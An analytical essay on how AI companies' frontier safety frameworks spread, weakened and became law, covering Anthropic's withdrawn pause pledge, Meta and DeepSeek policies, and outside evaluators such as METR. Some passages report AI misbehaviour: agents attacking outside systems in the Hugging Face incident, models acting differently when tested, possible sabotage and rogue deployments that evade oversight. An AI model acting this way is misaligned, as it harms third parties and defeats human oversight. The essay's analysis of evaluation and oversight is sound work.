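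Unusual choices are better evidence of borrowing. An ordinary corporate risk register would cover weapons and hacking, but few would list the danger that AI might automate AI research, as the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon all do. This worry was common among people who study AI risk long before it was common in corporate policy, which suggests that Microsoft and Amazon took it from the earlier frameworks or from the same experts. Magic also lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", a phrase from METR's research on AI agents.

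It is much harder to say which company a later adopter copied. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, has a framework that covers the same three dangers as Anthropic's: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. But these are nearly the same three that METR finds most common across all the frameworks, so Amazon could have arrived at them by reading several. Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime investor, rates capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, the scale OpenAI used in its first framework. But security engineers have graded software flaws on that scale for years, and Microsoft employs many of them, so it may not have taken the scale from OpenAI.

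An exception for competition may have spread along with the policies. METR's 2023 proposal suggested that developers allow themselves to depart from their commitments if less careful rivals raced ahead, provided they openly told their staff, board and governments that they were no longer scaling safely. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded contains such a clause. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the ground that its contribution to the total risk would be small. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it weigh the extra risk from its model against what competitors have already released. Google DeepMind may have borrowed the idea, but any company in a close race has reason to think of it independently.

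The best-documented case of outside help is G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. Stelling and colleagues wrote their study at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, and they disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. G42 ranked third of the twelve companies, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. Its lead over them comes entirely from governance, where it scored 38% against a median of 20%. On the other three parts of the assessment it averaged about 20%, while Google DeepMind and Meta each averaged about 23%. G42 is the only company with a dedicated management committee for AI risk, and it made the strongest promise of outside audits. Banks and nuclear operators have long had both, and SaferAI's criteria draw on such industries. SaferAI may have brought these practices to G42, or its graders may have given more credit to a document written in their own terms.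 Either way, SaferAI's help seems to have influenced the text in ways that the common deadline cannot explain.

### What they left out

The grading study shows which parts did not spread. The researchers divided their 65 criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with lower marks for "may" than for "will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. They graded only what the frameworks promise, so a company could score badly for a vague document despite excellent private procedures, or well for promises it ignored.

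Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Far fewer let anyone else check or overrule the decision. Eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify.

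Stelling and colleagues offer a partly different explanation, that some of the missing practices do not exist yet. Nobody knows how to estimate the probability that a model will escape its developer's control, so there is no method for a company to copy. The median score for safeguards against that danger was 6%. The explanation fits risk analysis, where a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 39%. It does not explain the gaps in governance, where such a company would score 75%. Risk officers and audit departments have existed for decades, and several of the best examples are in rivals' public documents, yet most companies still left them out.

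Some good ideas failed to spread even when a leading company adopted them. OpenAI's first framework set up a team to look for kinds of risk that weren't on its list. Although the framework was public and OpenAI was the best-known company in the industry, no company, including OpenAI, now scores above 10% on looking for new kinds of risk. OpenAI dropped the provision when it revised the framework.

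The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code. It explicitly excludes the risk that a model might replicate itself, because Cohere considers research on such dangers immature. Cohere's customers may well care more about the risks it chose. But a count of adopters includes Cohere's framework and Anthropic's as the same practice, even though they address different risks.

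xAI kept the subject but weakened the promises. Its draft of February 2025 met the deadline, and the final version followed in August. In between, in July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 had also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in the draft, and the final version no longer contained those thresholds. In *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), the Future of Life Institute nonetheless lists xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", a label it based on the company's own survey answer.

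### Where the practice stalled

Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories, from start-ups such as Mistral to large firms such as IBM and Samsung, never produced a full framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish one, and complained that its leaders play down or dismiss the most severe risks. A company that thinks these risks are imaginary has no reason to plan for them. The commitments also carried no penalty, so a signatory that missed the deadline lost only some reputation.

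None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, published a framework. Zhipu signed at the summit itself, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted before the Paris meeting, when it hoped that more Chinese signatories could help build a worldwide industry consensus. If nationality had made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the eight non-publishers would have been about 5%. That is suggestive, but three companies are too few to prove much.

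In December 2024 seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, pledging to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A revised version in July 2025 added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and gained five new signatories, but DeepSeek was not among the companies that signed it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The commitments have had little visible effect on whether companies publish safety results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).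 The count includes models released before any company had a safety framework, so the rate for recent models may be higher. Companies may also test privately, as DeepSeek has reportedly done for hacking ability and self-replication.

A missing broker cannot fully explain why Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu's Z.ai still had no published framework of their own in July 2026. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, had published a complete framework for companies to copy. It had "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that a model must not cross, with detailed thresholds for biological threats, hacking and loss of control. The fact that Chinese models were behind the frontier is not enough to explain it either, because Naver and Cohere were also behind and still published frameworks.

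Chinese regulation is a more likely reason. Companies that offer AI services to the public in China must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. These rules deal mainly with content, discrimination and individual rights rather than catastrophic risk, but they already make companies answer to an official body about safety. A voluntary promise to the public would bring a company less credit, and could cause trouble if the government later chose different standards. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called this deference "complete passivity". Testing methods have spread more easily. Zhang and colleagues cite one assessment that the Shanghai laboratory's tests for dangerous abilities increasingly resemble American and British ones.

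### When the practice became law

Lawmakers built on the voluntary frameworks, as Karnofsky and METR had hoped. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds and what precautions it takes when a model passes one. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The company must also report an incident within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

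New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Zhang and colleagues describe its text as nearly identical to California's. The maximum fine for repeat violations is higher, at $3 million, and companies have 72 hours to report safety incidents. Both states require developers to have a framework but let them decide much of its content. This could discourage ambitious promises, since a company that promises less has fewer ways to break the law. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

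The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for more detail. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Those that don't sign have to prove compliance in some other way. A framework under the code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when a model might reach the next tier. It must also cover the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

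The code also covers the governance practices that companies had not copied from one another. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must state in its framework who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. It also includes a checklist for companies. If more frameworks soon name a risk owner and an audit function, the code will be a more likely cause than any shared director or former colleague.

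A company that published a framework in 2024 chose to make a promise, whatever its motives, but a large developer that publishes one in California in 2026 is obeying the law. The Future of Life Institute noticed the laws' effect when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. To find influence between companies after 2025, a researcher has to look at what they promise beyond the legal minimum, and at developers these laws don't cover. Companies also influence one another indirectly through the law, since California's rules on thresholds are based on documents that METR and a few companies wrote.

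The first major test came on 3 December 2026, when DeepSeek published a policy on managing systemic risk, summarised in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are almost exactly the risks listed in the European code, which also uses the term "systemic risk". Stelling and colleagues credited only one of the twelve earlier adopters, Google DeepMind, with covering all four areas, so DeepSeek is more likely to have worked from the code than from a typical rival's framework. But the policy also has "red lines", like the Shanghai framework. And in September 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), official guidance that includes preventing loss of control among its principles. DeepSeek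 may have drawn on both Chinese documents as well as the code.

DeepSeek also adapted the practice to its business of releasing model weights for anyone to download. Once weights are public, a company can't add filters or cut off a dangerous user, as it could if it served the model from its own computers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has to test such models without the protections of its own service, because that is how other people will run them. A new ethics committee with at least seven members must approve the riskier releases.

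The policy sorts models into three tiers, separately for each danger, by comparing them with other companies' models. A model weaker than the best downloadable one can be released after an ordinary safety assessment. A model that matches or beats it needs further analysis, safeguards and the committee's approval. For a model that reaches the level of the best closed models, DeepSeek must also document a sufficient margin of safety below its red lines before releasing the weights. Both boundaries between tiers move with the industry. A model that would need the committee's approval today could be released after an ordinary assessment next year if a rival, or DeepSeek itself, had released a stronger downloadable model by then, even though it would be just as useful to someone planning an attack.

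## How the promise to pause alone was withdrawn

DeepSeek's boundaries move with whatever its competitors have released, while Anthropic started from nearly the opposite position. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the company's original policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This promise was unilateral, meaning that it applied whatever competitors did. Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. The company now has more modest unilateral promises and some conditional commitments, which bind only if competitors do the same.

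### The exception grew first

Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), written for the AI governance research group GovAI, compares the exceptions in successive versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

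The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to admit how high the overall risk was, including the risk from its own models, and work hard to persuade the American government to regulate.

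This is closer to the exception METR proposed in 2023 for companies whose rivals raced ahead than to Anthropic's first policy. Karnofsky, who began advising Anthropic around when the second version came out, may have brought the exception with him. But Anthropic could also have taken it directly from METR, whose text was public and with whom it had worked from the start.

The exception changed from something like self-defence in 2023 to something close to ordinary competition in 2024. The argument for the 2024 exception is also easy to reuse. Once one company has released a dangerous model with poor safeguards, each later company can argue that its own model adds little risk. Each may be right, but if they all reason this way, none has a reason to hold back.

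### What Anthropic still promises to do alone

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. For each capability threshold, it lists the company's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do. It hopes to advance the recommendations by example, research and lobbying, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

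| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its current protections, including filters that block dangerous requests | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
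| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon | Make a similar argument about much better-resourced attackers |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, the company's monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the model will not do this |
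| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, examine its models' behaviour and publish externally reviewed reports | Make strong arguments about attackers backed by top-tier states, malicious employees and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations in the first and third rows, so the split makes little difference there for now. It gives no such assurance about new weapons or automated research. For both, it thinks the industry would probably need security at about Level 4 on a scale devised by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Williams and Freund describe this level as protection against states stealing a model's weights. Anthropic previously treated this level as a requirement for itself but now only recommends it.

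Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause alone. Williams and Freund point out that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would stop even if it failed to carry out its own plans. They describe how Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. This change matters because companies know little about one another's safeguards. When Anthropic could not tell what its competitors were doing, the old policy required it to keep its safeguards strong, whereas the new one lets it proceed with weaker ones.

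Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists what Anthropic calls public goals, rather than hard commitments, for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's public models and from any internal model that poses significant extra risk. It must also explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

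Part of the old exception remains in these reports. If the danger from AI across the industry is high, and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that danger, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that the public couldn't judge its conclusions. Version 3.0 defined a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

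### A written promise to copy

An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Under one, if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Under another, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of safety, again delaying if necessary.

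The last commitment applies to individual safeguards, and to models of any ability. If a competitor's safeguard reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match or beat it. It won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

This written rule makes one company's adoption of a practice another's stated reason to adopt it. Williams and Freund welcome it and want other developers to make the same promise. But it covers only improvements that take few resources, and only when Anthropic has strong evidence that the competitor has made them. The failures to copy described earlier suggest that companies can read about a good practice for years without adopting it. A promise to copy does more to overcome reluctance than to overcome secrecy or a lack of resources. Karnofsky himself thinks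 the commitments about competitors have fairly small benefits and risks, because they mostly signal what Anthropic intends.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

The policy gives competition as the reason. It says that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" if competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

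Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025, put more weight on flaws in the old design. The next level of safeguards would have required protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the business almost as severely. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that a model was still below the threshold. Karnofsky had felt that pressure, though he didn't think staff had made unreasonable decisions.

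Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. Nine months later, after considerable effort that included a large randomised trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected developers to spend a long time unable to show either. He argued that a company that paused during that time would look alarmist, while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire.

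He said the policy had worked best when it set a difficult but achievable goal. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons because the policy required it and everyone in the company knew that. He hoped the Roadmap would create the same pressure. People had felt less urgency about an unreachable security standard, since they could only attempt something desperate or make small improvements and hope.

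Neither explanation requires that Anthropic copied a rival. If competition was the reason, the company was responding to what it expected competitors to do, since it acknowledged that none had yet raced past it during a pause. The unreachable security standard would have been a problem even for a company without competitors, although such a company could have waited.

### Was it a promise?

The most detailed case that Anthropic broke its word is *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. He accepts that since Anthropic was not going to keep its promises, it was right to say so in advance. But people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to support the company or work there. He thinks a company that breaks a promise for good reasons should still face consequences for having made it.

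The policy always allowed for revisions and exceptions, as Anthropic's defenders can point out, but Mowshowitz cites what employees said about it at the time. The 2023 policy said "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fell behind. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were vague, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that they were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since maintained that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

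Habryka is a longstanding critic recalling private conversations, so his account alone is weak evidence. Drake Thomas's admission is more persuasive because he works at Anthropic and supports the new policy. He wrote that the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented a much more ironclad commitment than the company now accepts. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also agreed that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

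Williams and Freund were at first unhappy with the change but came to see it more favourably. As they see it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and then used the exception, or dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last, because a company that relies on an exception has an incentive to understate how much risk it is adding. They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

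They regret losing the pause partly because it would have been a credible signal, since a company loses money by withdrawing its best model from sale but not by publishing a worrying report. Chris Painter of METR raised the related concern that, without a fixed threshold to set off an alarm, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that would prompt anyone to act.

The loss of trust also affects conditional commitments, because each developer has to believe that the others are doing what they have published. Karnofsky wants people to judge revisions on their merits and not treat every loosening as dishonourable. But Mowshowitz points out that public anger at broken promises was the only thing enforcing them. If companies can revise their promises without much embarrassment, a competitor's published policy becomes weaker evidence of what that competitor will do, and Anthropic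 needs strong evidence before its most demanding conditional promise takes effect.

### Who has to go first

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed how much a crowd's behavior can depend on one person. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. In one example, a crowd of 100 has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually everyone is rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, only one person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, but an observer who saw only the outcomes would think the people in them were very different.

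Take four AI developers deciding whether to hold models back until their safeguards are ready. They will do it once 0, 1, 2 and 3 others have. If *F*(*k*) is the number of developers with a threshold of *k* or less, and *n* is the number holding back, then at each step

*n*(next) = *F*(*n*).

At the start *n* is 0. One developer will hold back even if no others do, so *F*(0) = 1 and *n* rises to 1. Then *F*(1) = 2, *F*(2) = 3 and *F*(3) = 4, so all four end up holding back. If the first developer's threshold is 1 instead of 0, *F*(0) becomes 0, so nobody starts and *n* stays at 0, even though the other three developers have not changed.

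The four could still all cooperate if a law or a shared deadline brought them in at once, because each would see three others holding back and no threshold is higher than three. The group can therefore settle with all four cooperating or with none. But cooperation would now be fragile. If one of the two developers with threshold 1 dropped out for reasons of its own, the remaining three would each see only two others holding back, so the one with threshold 3 would leave. The developer with threshold 2 would then see only one other and leave too, and the last would have no others holding back with it. A unilateral commitment can therefore start cooperation and also keep it from collapsing completely.

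Anthropic's original promise gave it a threshold of roughly 0, at least until the exception grew. Its new threshold depends on the situation. It is still 0 when Anthropic has a clear lead, and it is 1 for an easy safeguard, because one competitor's example is enough. For a burdensome delay without a lead, Anthropic wants strong evidence about every competitor at the same level, which means a threshold of 3 in a group of four. The new policy should help easy practices spread but do much less for burdensome ones.

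With a threshold that high, one uncooperative competitor can also keep the others from holding back. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that coordinated efforts fail if one party doesn't comply, and that Meta under Mark Zuckerberg is unlikely to adopt the slower pace that rival leaders called for that autumn. In the threshold model, one refusal defeats coordination only if the others insist on unanimity. If three developers have thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 and a fourth will never join, the first three still hold back.

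The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that each additional participant makes the others more willing to join. Karnofsky believes the reverse is true of some companies close behind the leaders, which would treat a competitor's pause as a chance to overtake it, and no threshold can describe such a company. The model also counts every developer equally, although the leader gives up more by pausing than a company two years behind does, and its pause matters more. It assumes that developers can see what the others are doing, which real ones often can't. It also assumes that they decide one after another without talking, whereas companies that would each pause if others did could agree to pause together, or a government could make them.

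A developer's threshold also depends on what counts as joining. Publishing a promise to pause is much easier than keeping it, so a developer could have a threshold of 0 for the promise and a much higher one for the pause. Karnofsky's account suggests this was roughly Anthropic's position all along.

### How organisations drop what others are dropping

Research on other industries suggests that organisations can follow each other in abandoning a practice, as they do in adopting one. Henrich Greve's *Jumping Ship* (1995) found that American radio stations were more likely to drop an easy-listening format after other stations had done so. Managers who are unsure whether a format has a future can treat other stations' departures as evidence. But a shrinking audience would also lead many stations to drop the format at about the same time, so the strength of the finding depends on how well the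 study separated the stations' influence on each other from local conditions.

Abandoning a practice can also be less embarrassing once other companies have done so. In *Safety in Numbers* (2001), Christina Ahmadjian and Patricia Robinson studied the decline of permanent employment in Japan, using data on companies that cut staff between 1990 and 1997. Economic trouble set off the cuts, but social pressure influenced which companies made them and when. Large, old, well-regarded and wholly Japanese-owned companies resisted at first. As cuts became common, these traits made less difference, and Ahmadjian and Robinson argue that each additional company that cut staff attracted less notice and criticism.

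Practices that organisations adopt by imitation may be especially easy to lose. In *Fool's Gold* (2001), Hayagreeva Rao, Greve and Davis found that stock analysts tended to start covering a company when their peers had recently done so. Analysts who followed their peers overestimated the company's future profits and were more likely to stop covering it later. They had judged the company's quality by their peers' interest in it, which was a poor guide.

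The analysts' experience doesn't fit Anthropic, which had helped to create the practice and dropped part of it after trying for two and a half years to carry it out. It could fit some of the companies that published frameworks for the February 2025 deadline with little conviction. The Japanese study is more worrying. Anthropic had the strongest reputation for caution and took most of the criticism for openly withdrawing the promise, so a company that does the same now can expect a milder reaction. Williams and Freund fear that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. Karnofsky hopes that others will copy the new policy, including its reports. He thinks that companies with little interest in safety would have abandoned a promise to pause as soon as it put them at any disadvantage.

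### Did others follow?

Much of the loosening came before version 3.0. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the developers that have weakened or voided their pledges to pause. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), published late that year, still cites OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. If the two companies loosened their pledges in those frameworks, they cannot have been copying Anthropic's change of February 2026. They could have been copying Anthropic's exception of October 2024 or METR's proposal of 2023.

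Anthropic has revised its policy four times since. On 2 April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations that its commitments about competitors don't cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, describes the changes as mostly clarifications. The addition answers some of the criticism, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing. Later in April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

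The changes of 8 July tightened one disclosure rule and loosened another. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now requires the company to disclose when it leaves something out of a public Risk Report. But the company only has to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, instead of almost all staff as before. Anthropic said some details were too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

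The commitments about competitors are the same in version 3.4 as in February, but the definition that triggers two of them has changed. A model now counts as highly capable when it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In July Anthropic specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools are greatly speeding up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. It argued that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. Even so, a change like this can postpone the point at which Anthropic must delay a model.

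Meta is the best test of whether version 3.0 influenced a competitor, because it issued a new framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, six weeks later. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls Meta's new framework "more rigorous" than the original of February 2025. METR's comparison had found conditions for halting development in the earlier framework. In the new one, the heading for the most dangerous models is "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta will continue developing such a model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Elsewhere the document is stricter, requiring safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower before work continues. The new framework still includes the promise to stop, but Meta has made it less prominent and left itself room to interpret it.

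Meta does not seem to have borrowed Anthropic's main argument, that a company cannot hold back alone. Meta's rules for the most dangerous models make no exception for reckless competitors. To decide which catastrophes to plan for, Meta asks whether they would already be possible without general-purpose AI, and a rival's release of a dangerous model doesn't change that baseline. One possible loophole is that a model can reach the highest level by "uniquely" enabling an attack, so Meta could argue that its model isn't unique if a rival's could enable the same attack. Even that argument would be very different from Anthropic's.

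Meta did adopt something like Anthropic's new reports. It plans to assess the risks of models it uses internally and, where appropriate, send summaries to the authorities. The resemblance is limited, because Anthropic publishes its assessments. Williams and Freund note that California's law already requires regular reports on catastrophic risk. That requirement is a simpler explanation for Meta's plan than Anthropic's influence. Meta had also probably begun writing its framework before Anthropic announced its change, since six weeks would have been little time to write one with a new section on loss of control.

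By October Meta had renamed the document the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Singhal reports that version 2.1 keeps the promise to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and objects that Meta decides what is acceptable. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 more openly judges risk relative to what people can already download, but DeepSeek has its own reason to make that comparison because it gives away its model weights.

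## How outside evaluators gained access to developers

Anthropic's most demanding conditional promises depend on strong evidence about its competitors' safeguards, but developers have little reason to show one another this evidence. An outside evaluator that several developers trust could see it instead. Since 2023, outside evaluators have gone from testing unfinished models remotely to working in developers' offices. They can now check claims they once had to take on trust, although developers still decide much of what they may see and publish.

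### From the model to the company's own evidence

In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. It looked at whether the models could acquire money, copy themselves to other computers and become hard to shut down, and concluded that the versions it tested could not. But it could not train GPT-4 further to bring out hidden abilities, and it did not have access to the version that OpenAI released.

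METR did its early work under non-disclosure agreements and without the access a proper evaluation needs, and it did not present that work as an audit. It wanted to correct the impression that it officially oversaw the companies and would warn the public about anything alarming. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* lists what a larger role would depend on, including whether companies were keen to work with METR and give it enough access. METR's staff thought the companies' reluctance to share information was a bigger obstacle than a lack of evaluators or expertise.

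The British and American governments also set up institutes for AI safety. METR belongs to the American institute's consortium, and Britain's AI Security Institute partners with METR and funds it.

Even a well-run test of the finished model leaves out a lot. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do harm in that time, for example by corrupting its successor. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to warning signs, which an evaluator cannot learn from the model. And models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo adds that testing final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's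 agents attacked outside computer systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The tests also became less informative as models improved. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had managed in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Evaluators therefore had a practical reason to ask for more access, whatever other companies were allowing.

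Developers had already begun to share some internal information. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 included an "assurance checklist", and METR left some of the checklist's details and wording out of the published version. Lucas Sato of METR said the other omissions were longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of them affected the conclusions.

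That October, Anthropic let METR examine the company's argument as well as its models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR read the unredacted drafts, asked follow-up questions and received further private evidence in writing and in conversation. It considered this more access than it had received in any earlier evaluation, and it agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

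### Four companies at once

In early 2026 METR extended this approach to four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concludes that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop.

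Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval. This time METR needed the companies' approval to disclose their private information, but not to publish the report as a whole. It showed them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response.

Any company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether xAI is absent from the report because METR did not invite it, because it declined, or because it started and then withdrew. Nor can they tell whether any of the four companies stayed only because it liked the findings.

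### Getting the results to the public

Developers often publish outside evaluators' findings in their own system cards, as OpenAI did with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, so publication depends on the developer. When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, there was no card in which such findings would usually appear.

METR now publishes its own summaries, such as the one on Claude Mythos 5, so the public can read an outsider's account of these models without relying on the developer's. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes summaries of pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but has no similar entry for a model from Google, Meta or xAI. The list is incomplete, since it omits the Mythos 5 summary and the GPT-5 evaluation, but it suggests that the practice is much better established at OpenAI and Anthropic than across the industry.

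### The September pledges

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing access to a developer, similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such evaluators whatever its competitors did. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the results. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

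OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge the same day, 12 September. The Hugging Face incident had given both companies a reason to act, but it doesn't explain why both chose this remedy on the same day and described it as "employee-like access". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's. This is one of the clearest cases of one developer following another, and it needed no shared director, investor or evaluator because Anthropic's pledge was public.

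Anthropic was closer to fulfilling Amodei's pledge than its announcement might suggest, because the pledge extended something the company had already tried. In March, a METR employee had tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, in a project that a member of Anthropic's staff initiated. METR had also begun a longer assessment there on 12 August, a month before the pledge. OpenAI had yet to work out the terms of what Altman was promising.

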